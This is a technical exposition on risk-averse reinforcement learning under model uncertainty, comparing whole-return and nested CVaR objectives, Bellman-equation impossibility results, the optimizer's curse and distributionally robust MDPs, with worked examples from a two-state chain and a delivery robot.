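### The two-state chain again

In the two-state chain from Benyamine and colleagues, the chance $x$ of staying in Start is uniform between 0 and 1. If the model stays fixed and $\gamma=1/2$, the mean value is $2\ln 2$, about 1.386. The every-step equation, with the mean as its risk measure, gives $V = 1 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 V$, so $V = 4/3$, the same as plugging in the average $x$.

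The gap arises because, when the model is fixed, staying in Start once is evidence that $x$ is high, which makes another stay more likely. The probability of staying twice is $\mathbb{E}[x^2] = 1/3$ with a fixed $x$, but only $1/4$ if $x$ is redrawn at each step.

Now treat the payments as costs, so that a long stay is bad, and take CVaR at $q=1/2$. The worst half of the models has $x$ between 1/2 and 1. Applied once, the risk measure averages the chain's value over that range:

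$$2\int_{1/2}^{1}\frac{dx}{1-x/2} = 4\ln 1.5 \approx 1.622.$$

At every step, the worst half of the draws has an average $x$ of 3/4, so $V = 1 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34 V$, which gives $V = 1.6$. Applying the risk measure at every step is slightly less cautious here than applying it once.

The difference is small mainly because the discount is so heavy. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it grows:

| Discount factor | Models averaged | Cost, applied once | Cost, applied at every step |
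|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All | 1.386 | 1.333 |
| 0.5 | Worst half | 1.622 | 1.600 |
| 0.9 | All | 2.558 | 1.818 |
| 0.9 | Worst half | 3.788 | 3.077 |

If the payments are rewards again, the worst half of the models has $x$ below 1/2. With $\gamma=1/2$, the whole-return score is then $4\ln(4/3)$, about 1.151, and the every-step score is $8/7$, about 1.143. The every-step score is again lower, which now makes it more cautious because the payments are rewards. So even in this small example, which form is more cautious depends on whether staying is good or bad.

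In the cost version, drawing a new model at every step lowers the score because a bad draw no longer persists, but applying the risk measure at every step raises it. Suppose we draw a new model at every step but still apply the risk measure only once, to the whole discounted cost. That cost has a mean of 4/3 and a standard deviation of about 0.20. The worst half of any distribution averages at most one standard deviation above the mean, so the score falls from 1.622 to at most 1.54. Applying the risk measure at every step then raises it to 1.6.

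### When errors cancel

The second effect can be far larger than the first. Suppose a run adds up 100 independent errors, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the designer wants a safety margin equal to the CVaR at $q=0.1$. The worst tenth of a standard normal variable averages about 1.755. The sum of the errors has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100}=10$, so applying the risk measure once to the sum gives a margin of about 17.5. Applying it to each error in turn gives $100\times 1.755$, or about 175.

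With $n$ independent errors the ratio is $\sqrt n$, so it worsens as runs get longer. The every-step form does not account for good and bad draws cancelling over the run.

The larger margin would be right if a single unknown error were repeated 100 times, because the total would then have a standard deviation of 100 and a CVaR of 175 even with the risk measure applied once. In this example, applying the measure at every step treats the errors as independent but gives the same margin as if they were identical.

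### The price of a fixed model

If the model really is fixed, the whole-return objective looks like the obvious choice. The trouble is solving it. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, study the score

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[J_{p,r}(\pi)\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_q\big[J_{p,r}(\pi)\big],$$

a mixture of the mean and CVaR over the models, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. They show that finding the best policy is NP-hard, whether or not the policy may randomize. The hardness comes from the plain average, which is the case $\lambda=0$. Two equally likely models are enough to cause it, according to a 2007 result that Benyamine and colleagues cite.

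A proof that sets $\lambda=0$ does not establish whether CVaR at some fixed $q$ below 1 is also hard to optimize, and Benyamine and colleagues list that case as unresolved. A simple construction seems to show that it is hard. It starts with any set of models for which the average is hard to optimize, scales their probabilities to add up to $q$, and gives the remaining $1-q$ to an extra model in which the first transition leads to the highest possible reward forever. The extra model is never among the worst fraction $q$, so the CVaR is the plain average over the original models (apart from one step of discounting) and is just as hard to optimize.

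The best policy may also need randomness or memory, as it could under the worst-case criterion. Suppose the delivery robot reaches a building with two doors. One is locked, and the robot's designer thinks it is equally likely to be either door. Getting through earns a reward of 1, and each failed try multiplies the eventual reward by 0.9.

A robot that always tries the left door earns 1 under one model and 0 under the other, for an average of 0.5. If it tosses a coin to choose a door on each try, it earns $0.5/(1-0.45)$, about 0.909, under both models. If it tries the left door and then the right, it earns 1 or 0.9, for an average of 0.95, but it has to remember the first try.

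If the lock changes at random before every try, all three policies earn 0.909, and remembering earlier tries doesn't help. Lobo and colleagues make the same point about chemotherapy. A patient's response so far helps predict their next one, but a policy can't use that information if the model treats the patient as changing at every step.

With $q=1/2$, the every-step equation gives every policy in the door example a value of 0. It applies the risk measure to each door separately, and that door is locked in the worst half of the models, so $V = 0.9V$. The per-state variant applies the risk measure to both doors together, under the same draw. If the robot tosses a coin, one of its two options always works, and the value is 0.909 again.

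Applying risk at every step makes computation much easier. For a coherent risk measure, repeatedly applying the Bellman equation state by state converges to a unique solution, and some memoryless policy is optimal.

### Which measures satisfy a Bellman equation

A risk measure whose whole-return score also satisfied a Bellman equation would be convenient. The worst case has this property if the models are rectangular, and Benyamine and colleagues tried to find all the other measures that have it.

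Let $\rho$ act directly on returns, so that higher is better, and let $V_p(s)$ be the ordinary value of a state under model $p$. The whole-return score from state $s$ is $U(s) = \rho(V_p(s))$. A Bellman equation would require

$$U(s) = \rho\Big(\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,U(s')\Big]\Big)$$

in every state and for every policy without memory. The theorem asks which $\rho$ make this hold in every finite MDP where the transitions out of different states are independent and any blend of two possible models is also possible. Among monotone, law-invariant measures that aren't constant, the answer is:

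- for a fixed model, only the worst case and the best case;
- for a model redrawn at every step, only those two and the mean.

The list is the same if the equation describes the best policy rather than a given one. The only coherent distortion measures it includes are the two extremes, the mean and the worst case. It excludes all others, including the Wang transform and CVaR at any $q$ strictly between 0 and 1.

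The two-state chain shows why the mean fails for a fixed model. Its whole-return value in Start is 1.386, but substituting this into the right-hand side gives $1 + \tfrac14\times 1.386$, or about 1.347.

Using one risk measure for the objective and a different one inside the equation doesn't help, because Benyamine and colleagues prove that any such pair that works in every MDP must be the same measure. They also prove a version that replaces monotonicity with a continuity condition on the quantiles. This version also excludes the worst and best cases, so only the mean works for redrawn models and no measure works for fixed ones.

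The theorem is about equations that must hold in every MDP of the class. CVaR could still satisfy a Bellman equation in a particular MDP, and methods that don't rely on such an equation could still work. The theorem explains why two decades of work on robust MDPs produced no third tractable model of the same kind, despite plenty of interest in VaR and CVaR.

### How the proof works

The proof begins with one small MDP in which the agent has no choices. From Start it moves to Left with an unknown probability $Z$ and otherwise to Right. The expected return from Left is $X$ and from Right is $Y$, both unknown because they depend on later transitions. All three are independent. The Bellman equation replaces $X$ and $Y$ with their scores, so it holds only if

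$$\rho\big(\gamma[ZX + (1-Z)Y]\big) = \rho\big(\gamma[Z\rho(X) + (1-Z)\rho(Y)]\big).$$

The agent never leaves the same uncertain state twice, so it makes no difference here whether the model is fixed or redrawn.

Much follows from this one equation. A first argument shows that $\rho(c)=c$ for any constant $c$. Setting $Z=1$ then gives $\rho(\gamma X)=\gamma\rho(X)$, which leads to positive homogeneity and excludes the entropic risk measure. Setting $Z=1/2$ gives

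$$\rho(X+Y) = \rho(X)+\rho(Y) \quad \text{for independent } X \text{ and } Y,$$

which excludes CVaR. For example, let $X$ and $Y$ be uniform on $[0,1]$ and take $q=1/2$. Each has a CVaR of 1/4, which adds up to 1/2. The worst half of their sum averages 2/3, because the two are rarely both bad. This is the cancellation from the 100 errors again, and it shows that CVaR's failure doesn't depend on the model staying fixed.

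The next step uses a 2024 theorem by Mu and colleagues. Every monotone, law-invariant measure that is additive for independent variables and leaves constants unchanged is a weighted average of entropic measures,

$$\rho(X) = \int \frac{1}{a}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{aX}\big]\,dm(a),$$

where $m$ is a probability distribution over $a$. The value $a=0$ stands for the mean, $-\infty$ for the worst case and $+\infty$ for the best.

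Positive homogeneity rules out nearly all of these. Multiplying $X$ by a constant has the same effect as stretching the scale of $a$, so stretching must leave $m$ unchanged. If $m$ gave some weight to values of $a$ between 1 and 2, stretching by 3, by 9 and so on would put the same weight between 3 and 6, between 9 and 18 and so on, making the total weight infinite. All the weight must therefore be at $-\infty$, 0 and $+\infty$, so $\rho$ is a mixture of the minimum, the mean and the maximum.

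Setting $Y=0$ in the original equation gives another condition, $\rho(ZX)=\rho(Z)\rho(X)$ for independent non-negative variables. A half-and-half mixture of the mean and the minimum violates it. If $X$ and $Z$ are uniform on $[0,1]$, the mixture assigns each a value of 1/4, so $\rho(Z)\rho(X)=1/16$. The product $ZX$ has a mean of 1/4 and a minimum of 0, so $\rho(ZX)=1/8$. Benyamine and colleagues vary the end points of the two uniform distributions to show that every true mixture violates the condition. The three pure measures remain, and the two-state chain then rules out the mean for fixed models.

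The entropic measure is excluded because it lacks homogeneity, which is necessary when model uncertainty puts an expectation and a discount factor inside the risk measure. In MDPs with a known transition model, the risk measure acts on the random total of rewards, and the entropic family is the one that passes the corresponding test.

### What nested measures give up

The every-step objective satisfies a Bellman equation by definition. It escapes the theorem because it isn't law-invariant. Written out, its score has the form

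$$\rho\big(r_0 + \gamma\rho(r_1 + \gamma\rho(r_2 + \dots))\big),$$

and this depends on when each piece of uncertainty comes into play, as well as on how the total is distributed.

For the two uniform variables $X$ and $Y$, without discounting, CVaR at $q=1/2$ gives 2/3 if a single uncertain transition determines all of $X+Y$. If one transition determines $X$ and a later one determines $Y$, the nested score is 1/2, even though the total has the same distribution. A designer can therefore change a policy's score by splitting one long time step into two short ones, without changing anything about the robot.

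Applying risk at every step also makes the tail fraction harder to interpret. When risk is applied once, $q=0.1$ refers to the worst tenth of the models. The nested margin of 175 for the 100 errors is the average total when every error falls in its own worst tenth, which has probability $10^{-100}$. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) similarly notes that nested measures give Bellman-like recursions and consistency over time but are typically hard to interpret.

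The whole-return objective may not be consistent over time, meaning that a plan that looks best at the start may not look best later. Suppose a bridge on the robot's route is open in half of the models, giving a return of 100. If the bridge is closed, the robot can take the road, which always returns 40, or the towpath, which returns 70 if dry and 20 if flooded. The towpath is equally likely to be dry or flooded, whether or not the bridge is open.

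Before the robot sets out, with $q=1/2$, the worst half of the models are those with a closed bridge. Planning to take the road scores 40 and the towpath 45, so the towpath is better. If the robot then finds the bridge closed and applies the same measure to the remaining models, the worst half are those with a flooded towpath. The towpath now scores 20 and the road 40, so the robot switches to the road. When the measure is applied at every step, the robot plans to take the road from the beginning and keeps to that plan.

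This matters less if nothing reconsiders the plan. A designer can compute the whole policy in advance and have the robot carry it out, and then the towpath plan keeps its score of 45. Consistency is also fairly easy to arrange after the fact. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) takes a policy that no other policy beats uniformly and constructs step-by-step risk measures that make the policy time consistent. A stronger argument than consistency for applying risk at every step is that people can compute the result.

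### The optimizer's curse

The whole-return form has a statistical advantage even when the risk measure is the plain mean. An agent that picks the policy with the highest estimated return tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, because overestimated policies are more likely to be picked. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In reinforcement learning, it also draws the agent towards states where the model is least certain, since the estimates there have the largest errors.

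Lobo and colleagues measure the curse as the chosen policy's true return minus its estimated return, averaged over possible true models and data sets. A negative average means the policy's true return is lower than estimated, on average. They prove that the average is zero for the whole-return objective with $\lambda=0$, and zero or positive for any larger $\lambda$.

The proof takes the distribution $\mu$ to be the designer's beliefs about the true model, given the data. The estimate is the policy's mean return under $\mu$, which is also the expected true return. CVaR is never higher than the mean, so mixing it in cannot raise the estimate.

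The argument holds however the agent chose the policy, so searching harder can't bring the curse back. But the argument depends on the prior being right, and the theorem offers no protection if the prior rules out the true model.

The every-step form with $\lambda=0$ evaluates each policy under the average model, so it loses the guarantee. Lobo and colleagues compared the methods on an MDP with 5 states and 3 actions. They drew the true transition probabilities from a uniform prior and gave each method 100 transitions from a random policy. Optimizing a policy for the observed frequencies consistently led to significant disappointment. The every-step form reduced the disappointment slightly, and the whole-return form eliminated it.

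The experiment is more a check on the theorem than independent evidence for it, because it draws the true model from the prior that the method assumes. The curse also requires a choice between policies. The two-state chain has only one policy, and its average model gives an estimate of 1.333 when the expected true value is 1.386, so the outcome is better than estimated on average.

### How far apart the two forms can be

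Because the whole-return problem is so hard, a designer may want to solve the every-step problem instead and ask how much is lost by doing so. Lobo and colleagues bound this loss by going from one form to the other in two steps.

Their starting point is that the mixture of mean and CVaR equals the lowest weighted average return over a set of permitted weights. If model $i$ has probability $f_i$, its weight $\xi_i$ may lie anywhere between $(1-\lambda)f_i$ and $(1-\lambda+\lambda/q)f_i$, as long as the weights add up to 1. This gives three scores:

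$$\rho_S(\pi) = \min_{\xi}\sum_i \xi_i\,J_{p_i}(\pi), \qquad \rho_D(\pi) = \min_{\xi} J_{\bar p_\xi}(\pi), \qquad \bar p_\xi = \sum_i \xi_i\,p_i,$$

and $\rho_R$, which is like $\rho_D$ except that each state may have its own weights. The whole-return score is $\rho_S$, and $\rho_R$ is an every-step score. In between, $\rho_D$ blends the models into one before evaluating the policy. Because separate weights allow worse combinations, $\rho_R$ is never higher than $\rho_D$.

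Blending the models changes the score by at most

$$|\rho_D(\pi)-\rho_S(\pi)| \le \frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_1(\pi),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. To find $\epsilon_1$, count how often the policy visits each state under each model, discounting later visits, and take the largest total difference between any two models. If every model sends the policy to the same places equally often, $\epsilon_1$ is zero and blending changes nothing.

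Letting each state have its own weights adds an error $\epsilon_2$, which disappears if the models rank in the same order from best to worst at every state and action. Models with different amounts of wheel wear nearly meet this condition, because a model with more wear is worse nearly everywhere. If one model is bad on ramps and another on corners, separate weights combine the two into an environment that is bad on both.

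Overall, a policy that maximizes $\rho_R$ loses at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}\,\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2}{1-\gamma}$$

in whole-return score compared with the best policy, where $\epsilon_1$ is now the largest value for any policy.

The bound shows what drives the gap, but it is very loose. In the two-state chain with $\gamma=1/2$, the discounted visits to Start and End are 2 and 0 if $x=1$, and 1 and 1 if $x=0$. That makes $\epsilon_1=2$, so the blending bound for the mean is 2, which is at least as large as any return in the chain. The actual gap is 0.053. If $x$ lies between 0.45 and 0.55, the bound falls to about 0.18 and the gap to about 0.0005. The gap shrinks with the square of the uncertainty, while the bound shrinks only in proportion to it, so a designer with fairly good data probably loses much less than the bound suggests.

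### Adding to the state

The impossibility theorem concerns equations over the original states, so one way out is to add information to the state. For the mean, the missing information is what the agent has learned about the model. After $n$ stays in Start, the probability of another is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4. With $n$ as part of the state, the Bellman equation becomes

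$$V_n = 1 + \frac12\cdot\frac{n+1}{n+2}\,V_{n+1},$$

and its solution has $V_0 = 2\ln 2$, the correct whole-return mean. The enlarged problem is called a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Its drawback is size. The chain needs only a counter, but in general the state must include a probability distribution over all the remaining models, so the NP-hardness hasn't gone away.

Risk measures need something more. For a known transition model, Benyamine and colleagues list what earlier work adds to the state:

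| Risk measure | Addition to the state |
|---|---|
| Entropic, and entropic value-at-risk | The current time step |
| Value-at-risk | The risk level that still applies |
| CVaR | The rewards collected so far |

Tracking the remaining risk level gives the correct CVaR for a fixed policy. Research has shown that it fails as a way to find the best policy, although for some years it seemed to work for that too.

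*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) includes the agent's beliefs about the model in the state and optimizes the CVaR of the total reward the agent actually collects. This objective covers both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which is attractive if a single bad run would be a disaster. When the model is perfectly known, $\rho^+(J_{p,r}(\pi))$ reduces to the expected return, while Rigter's objective still penalizes low returns caused by chance.

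Keeping a running total doesn't solve the purely epistemic problem either, because the expected return under the model can't be determined from the rewards collected on one run. Another approach is to fix the weights $\xi$. The task is then to maximize an average over models, which can be represented as a Bayes-adaptive MDP. If the number of models is finite and policies may use both memory and randomness, the designer can solve this problem for each permitted set of weights and look for the set with the lowest optimal value.

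For the two doors with $q=1/2$, the least favourable weights are one half each, and the value is 0.95. The robot achieves this value under both models by tossing a coin once to choose which door to try first, then trying the other if the first is locked. Gradient methods can instead improve the whole-return score without a Bellman equation, as long as they can estimate the score's gradient. But if they are restricted to policies without memory, they can't exceed 0.909 in this example.

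## Robustness to a wrong model distribution

The scores so far all depend on the designer's model distribution $\mu$, which may be wrong. In the delivery example, the designer gave each of the five models a probability of 0.2, perhaps with little evidence. Coherent risk measures give some protection against such mistakes, because each one equals the worst average over a set of alternative distributions. If a single model holds for the whole run, however, the protection for the every-step objective is weaker than the published theorem suggests.

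### A set of alternative distributions

Let $Z$ be a cost that depends on the transition model. For a coherent measure,

$$\rho(Z) = \sup_{\beta\in\mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\beta}[Z(p)], \qquad \rho^+(Z) = \inf_{\beta\in\mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\beta}[Z(p)],$$

where the second formula is for rewards. This is the dual representation. Each $\beta$ is a reweighting of $\mu$: it multiplies every model's probability by some non-negative factor, and the results still add up to 1. The ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$ contains the permitted reweightings, and a larger set means more caution.

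For CVaR, the factor can be at most $1/q$. With five equally likely models and $q=0.4$, no model's weight may exceed $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$. An imaginary opponent who wants route A to look as bad as possible gives a weight of 0.5 to model 5, the worst model for A, and 0.5 to model 4, the next worst. The other three models get zero weight, so A's CVaR is $(50+80)/2 = 65$.

The score of 65 is therefore a lower bound on A's expected return for every distribution within the caps. If the true probability of model 5 is 0.5 and that of each other model is 0.125, A's expected return is 68.75. If model 5 has a probability of 0.7, which exceeds the cap, and the others have 0.075 each, the expected return is 61.25, which is below the bound.

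A distribution $\beta$ satisfies the caps exactly when $\mu = q\beta + (1-q)\nu$ for some distribution $\nu$, which means $\beta$ describes a part of $\mu$ with total weight $q$. If $\mu$ describes all the sites where a company might send its robots, CVaR at $q=0.4$ covers any customer whose sites make up at least 40% of the total, however unfavourable those sites are.

For a general concave distortion function $g$, the limits apply to groups of models as well as single ones. No event $A$ may receive more than $g$ of its original probability:

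$$\beta(A) \le g(\mu(A)).$$

We can see why by considering a cost of 1 if the model belongs to $A$ and 0 otherwise. The distortion formula gives this cost a risk of $g(\mu(A))$, while the dual representation gives the largest $\beta(A)$ over $\beta \in \mathcal{U}$, so the two are equal.

These limits are also sufficient. Rank $n$ equally likely models by cost, $z_1 \ge \dots \ge z_n$. Any $\beta$ within the limits satisfies

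$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[Z] = z_n + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(z_i - z_{i+1})\,\beta(\{1,\dots,i\}) \le z_n + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(z_i - z_{i+1})\,g\!\left(\tfrac{i}{n}\right) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i z_i.$$

The last expression is the distortion measure, and the opponent attains it by choosing the rank weights $w_i$. These weights stay within the limits only if $g$ is concave, because otherwise, for some $k$, another set of $k$ models has more total weight than the $k$ worst.

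Limiting each model's weight separately is enough for CVaR, but other distortion risk measures can also require limits on the combined weight of several models. Under the Wang transform with $\eta=0.75$, any one model can have a weight of at most 0.4635, and any two can have a combined weight of at most 0.6903. If only the single-model limit applied, the opponent could give models 5 and 4 a weight of 0.4635 each, which would lower A's score from 68.7 to 66.5.

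### Distributionally robust MDPs

Research on robust planning specifies ambiguity sets directly instead of deriving them from a risk measure. Xu and Mannor's distributionally robust MDP defines the set of admissible distributions using nested ranges for the uncertain parameters, each with its own confidence level.

In the two-state chain, for example, a designer might be at least 90% sure that the chance $x$ of staying in Start is between 0.4 and 0.6, and certain only that it is between 0 and 1. If staying earns a reward, the worst admissible distribution puts 0.9 of its weight on $x=0.4$ and 0.1 on $x=0$, so the average $x$ is 0.36. With $\gamma=1/2$ and a new $x$ at every step, the value of Start is $1/(1-0.18)$, or about 1.22. The value would be 1 if the designer planned for the worst $x$ in the outer range, and 1.25 if they planned for the worst $x$ in the inner range.

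Using the average $x$ is valid here because the model changes at every step. Grand-Clément proves that if the model is drawn independently at each step, and the agent doesn't observe the draw, the return depends only on the average model. A distributionally robust MDP is then an ordinary robust MDP whose set $\mathcal{P}$ contains the average models. The proof requires this set to be convex and closed, and the distributions for different states to vary independently. Under those conditions, an opponent who can pick a new distribution at every step can't reduce the return more than one who must keep the same distribution.

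Xu and Mannor showed such a reduction for their nested ranges, which makes the problem solvable in polynomial time under mild conditions. *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (Yu and Xu, 2015) extended the approach to a much wider class of distribution sets.

The term "distributionally robust" can cause confusion. Li and Shapiro (2023), in *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes*, apply it to a set of transition models, because each model is itself a distribution over next states. They show that, for all the common kinds of rectangular set, an opponent who commits to a model in advance is equivalent to one who chooses again at each step.

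### The ambiguity set inside the Bellman equation

Queeney and Benosman connect the two lines of work. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected discounted return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. Under a transition model $p$, the ordinary Bellman target is

$$\mathcal{T}_p Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

Their Lemma 1 moves the every-step objective's $\rho^+$ from the next-state expectation to the front of the whole target:

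$$\mathcal{T}_\rho Q(s,a) = \rho^+_{p\sim\mu_{s,a}}\big(\mathcal{T}_p Q(s,a)\big).$$

Taking the CVaR of the targets gives the same result as computing one target from the CVaR of the expected next-state values, because CVaR is positively homogeneous and translation invariant. Suppose that the reward is $r=2$, the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$, and the expected next-state values under five models are 50, 80, 85, 90 and 95. If CVaR averages the two lowest values, the CVaR of the targets is the average of $2+45=47$ and $2+72=74$, which is 60.5. The CVaR of the next-state values is 65, which gives the same target, $2+0.9\times 65=60.5$. An algorithm can therefore compute an ordinary target for each model and combine the targets afterwards.

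Theorem 1 applies the dual representation to the constrained problem, in which the agent maximizes the every-step reward score while keeping the every-step cost score within the budget $B$. According to the theorem, this is equivalent to

$$\max_\pi \inf_{\beta\in\mathcal{U}^+} \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\beta}\big[J_{p,r}(\pi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sup_{\beta\in\mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\beta}\big[J_{p,c}(\pi)\big] \le B.$$

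The proof replaces $\rho^+$ with its dual form at every state-action pair. This turns the every-step operator into the Bellman operator of a distributionally robust MDP, so the two problems have the same solution. Because the sets are rectangular, the worst choice at one pair never restricts the choice at another, and the separate choices combine into a single $\beta$.

The reward and the cost each have their own worst-case distribution over transition models. A slippery floor might reduce a robot's reward the most, while a floor with good grip lets it move fast enough to break a joint-speed limit. A policy that solves the problem has to stay within its cost budget on both floors.

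The every-step operator is a $\gamma$-contraction (Corollary 1). Suppose two estimates of $Q$ differ by at most $\delta$ at every state and action. Their expected next-state values then differ by at most $\delta$ under every model. Because the risk measure is monotone and translation invariant, applying it keeps the difference within $\delta$, and discounting reduces this bound to $\gamma\delta$. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same $Q$ from any starting point. With $\gamma=0.9$, 66 updates reduce the error to less than a thousandth of its initial size.

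Queeney and Benosman derive the contraction from their equivalence theorem, but Benyamine and colleagues prove it for their per-state version using only monotonicity and translation invariance. Value-at-risk has both of these properties, so iterating its every-step equation also converges, even though value-at-risk does not correspond to an ambiguity set of this kind.

### Why training needs no search for an adversary

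For a coherent distortion measure, the opponent's best choice in the "inf" of Theorem 1 is to rank the targets from worst to best and apply the weights $w_i$. Computing the "inf" therefore takes a sort and a weighted sum, rather than the search for a worst environment that makes robust training difficult. The ranking may change as the value estimates change during training, but the next sort updates it.

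The opponent affects only the computed targets, so nobody has to interfere with the robot while it collects data. But the algorithm needs targets under several models for the same state and action, so it must be able to sample from $\mu$.

This is convenient because the ambiguity set has a particular shape. For an arbitrary set of distributions, finding the worst $\beta$ can require solving an optimization problem at every state-action pair in every update.

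### A worst case with a smaller set

Combining these results shows that the every-step objective is itself a robust MDP, with the set of average models

$$\bar{\mathcal{P}}_{s,a} = \big\{\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\beta}[p] : \beta\in\mathcal{U}_{s,a}\big\}.$$

In the two-state chain with $x$ uniform, CVaR at $q=1/2$ can at most double the probability of any range of $x$, so the reweighted average of $x$ lies between 1/4 and 3/4. A planner who knew nothing about $\mu$ and prepared for the worst $x$ in that interval would get the same scores, as would a designer who applied the same CVaR to a $\mu$ with probability 1/2 on each of $x=1/4$ and $x=3/4$.

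Applying risk at every step is thus a worst-case method in which $\mu$ and $q$ determine the size of the uncertainty set, which makes it less of a compromise between the average and the worst case than it first appears. It still improves on choosing the set by an ad hoc rule, because the set automatically shrinks as the designer's uncertainty does.

The set is different if the risk measure covers aleatoric uncertainty instead. Grand-Clément shows that applying CVaR at each step to the random next state of a known model lets any next state's probability rise up to $1/q$ times its original value. If a robot has a 1% chance of slipping and $q=0.1$, the agent plans for a 10% chance, however precisely the engineer has measured the 1%. With risk over models, a well-measured 1% stays at 1%, because every model in $\mu$ gives slipping that probability.

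### When the model stays fixed

As written, the formula in Theorem 1 evaluates the whole run under one model drawn from $\beta$. If the risk measure is expectation, $\mathcal{U}$ contains only $\mu$, and the theorem implies that the value when the model is redrawn at every step equals the average of the values under fixed models. In the two-state chain with $\gamma=1/2$, these are 1.333 and 1.386, so the formula fails if $p$ stays fixed.

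The proof goes wrong where it treats the solution of the every-step equation as an average of $Q$ functions, each computed under a single model, but the equation averages again at every visit. The theorem is correct if $\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\beta}[J_p(\pi)]$ means that a new model is drawn at each visit to a state, as is usual in the theory of distributionally robust MDPs. It is also correct if the agent never returns to the same state and action, since each uncertain transition then occurs at most once.

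A product distribution treats the friction at one position as independent of the friction a millimetre away, so the problem remains even though a robot with continuous positions and speeds almost never returns to exactly the same state.

This difference can cause a policy to exceed its safety budget. With the chain's payments treated as costs, $\gamma=0.9$ and CVaR at $q=1/2$, the every-step cost is 3.08, so a designer with a budget of 3.1 would accept the policy. But if $x$ stays fixed during a run and its true distribution is uniform between 1/2 and 1, which the caps allow, the expected cost is 3.79, 22% over budget.

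For fixed models, the every-step score of 3.08 equals the whole-return CVaR at $q\approx 0.73$. The designer believes the policy can tolerate a doubling of any model's probability, but the score covers an increase of only about 37%. If the payments are rewards, the error is on the safe side in this example.

A weaker guarantee still holds for fixed models. The every-step problem is a robust MDP over $\bar{\mathcal{P}}$, so its scores are valid bounds for any fixed transition model in that set. In the chain, the cost is at most 3.08 for every fixed $x$ from 1/4 to 3/4. The cost is even lower for smaller $x$, so the bound holds for three quarters of the models under $\mu$, but the cost can reach 10 for the remaining quarter.

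The whole-return objective avoids this gap. Applying the dual representation directly to $J_p(\pi)$ gives the worst average over fixed models, as stated in Theorem 1, but this objective has no suitable Bellman equation.

### Models that $\mu$ leaves out

Reweighting multiplies probabilities, so it can't give weight to a model that has zero probability under $\mu$. Suppose a road closure would reduce route A's return to zero, but none of the five models includes it. The closure then has no effect on CVaR at any $q$, and even the worst-case measure gives A a score of 50.

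The every-step form covers slightly more, because its set contains averages of the models in $\mu$. If $\mu$ includes only $x=1/4$ and $x=3/4$, CVaR at $q=1/2$ also covers every $x$ between them, but no choice of $q$ covers $x=0.9$.

Including the road closure with a probability of 0.01 provides only limited protection, since CVaR at $q=0.4$ raises its weight to at most 0.025 and the Wang transform with $\eta=0.75$ raises it to at most 0.058. Designers who suspect they have underestimated rare failures therefore have a reason to prefer the Wang transform, or to give those failures more probability in the model distribution.

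The guarantee also concerns averages over models. Suppose five models are equally likely, and a policy's expected cost is 20 under three of them, 60 under the fourth and 130 under the fifth. With a budget of 100, the policy passes because its whole-return CVaR at $q=0.4$ is 95, even though its expected cost under the fifth model exceeds the budget by 30%. Queeney and Benosman acknowledge that the protection depends on the designer's choice of $\mu$ and $\rho$, and that their constraint covers only expected total cost. It does not, for example, forbid the agent from entering a dangerous state.

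### Exact values and learned values

The equivalence and the contraction apply to exact solutions, but deep reinforcement learning approximates $Q$ with a neural network. If every update misses its target by at most $\epsilon$ at every state and action, the contraction keeps the eventual error below about $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\epsilon$ when $\gamma=0.99$. Nobody can measure $\epsilon$ over all the states of a walking robot, and a network can be badly wrong in states that rarely appear in its data.

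Training may also fail to find the best policy for the learned values. Queeney and Benosman's theorem shows that two optimization problems are equivalent, but not that a training run solves either one. It therefore doesn't establish their claim that any policy trained with their framework is guaranteed to perform robustly and safely. The theorem also can't guarantee safety if no policy meets the budget under every distribution in $\mathcal{U}$.

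### Other ways to define the set

A designer can also define the ambiguity set by its distance from $\mu$. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta,\mu) = \sum_i \beta_i \log\frac{\beta_i}{\mu_i}.$$

Grand-Clément notes that the set with $\mathrm{KL}(\beta,\mu) \le \log(1/q)$ produces the entropic value-at-risk. This set contains every distribution that CVaR allows, because $\beta_i/\mu_i \le 1/q$ implies $\mathrm{KL}(\beta,\mu) \le \log(1/q)$. It also contains more extreme distributions. For route A at $q=0.4$, the worst distribution in the KL set gives model 5 a weight of about 0.82, compared with 0.5 under CVaR, which is why A's entropic value-at-risk is only 56.2. Like the CVaR set, the KL set can't add models to which $\mu$ gives zero weight.

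Wasserstein distances, also called transport distances, measure how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. An opponent who can change $\mu$ within a limited Wasserstein distance can therefore move probability to models that $\mu$ omits. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs* (2020) studies sets of distributions defined by this kind of limit as a less conservative alternative to robust MDPs.

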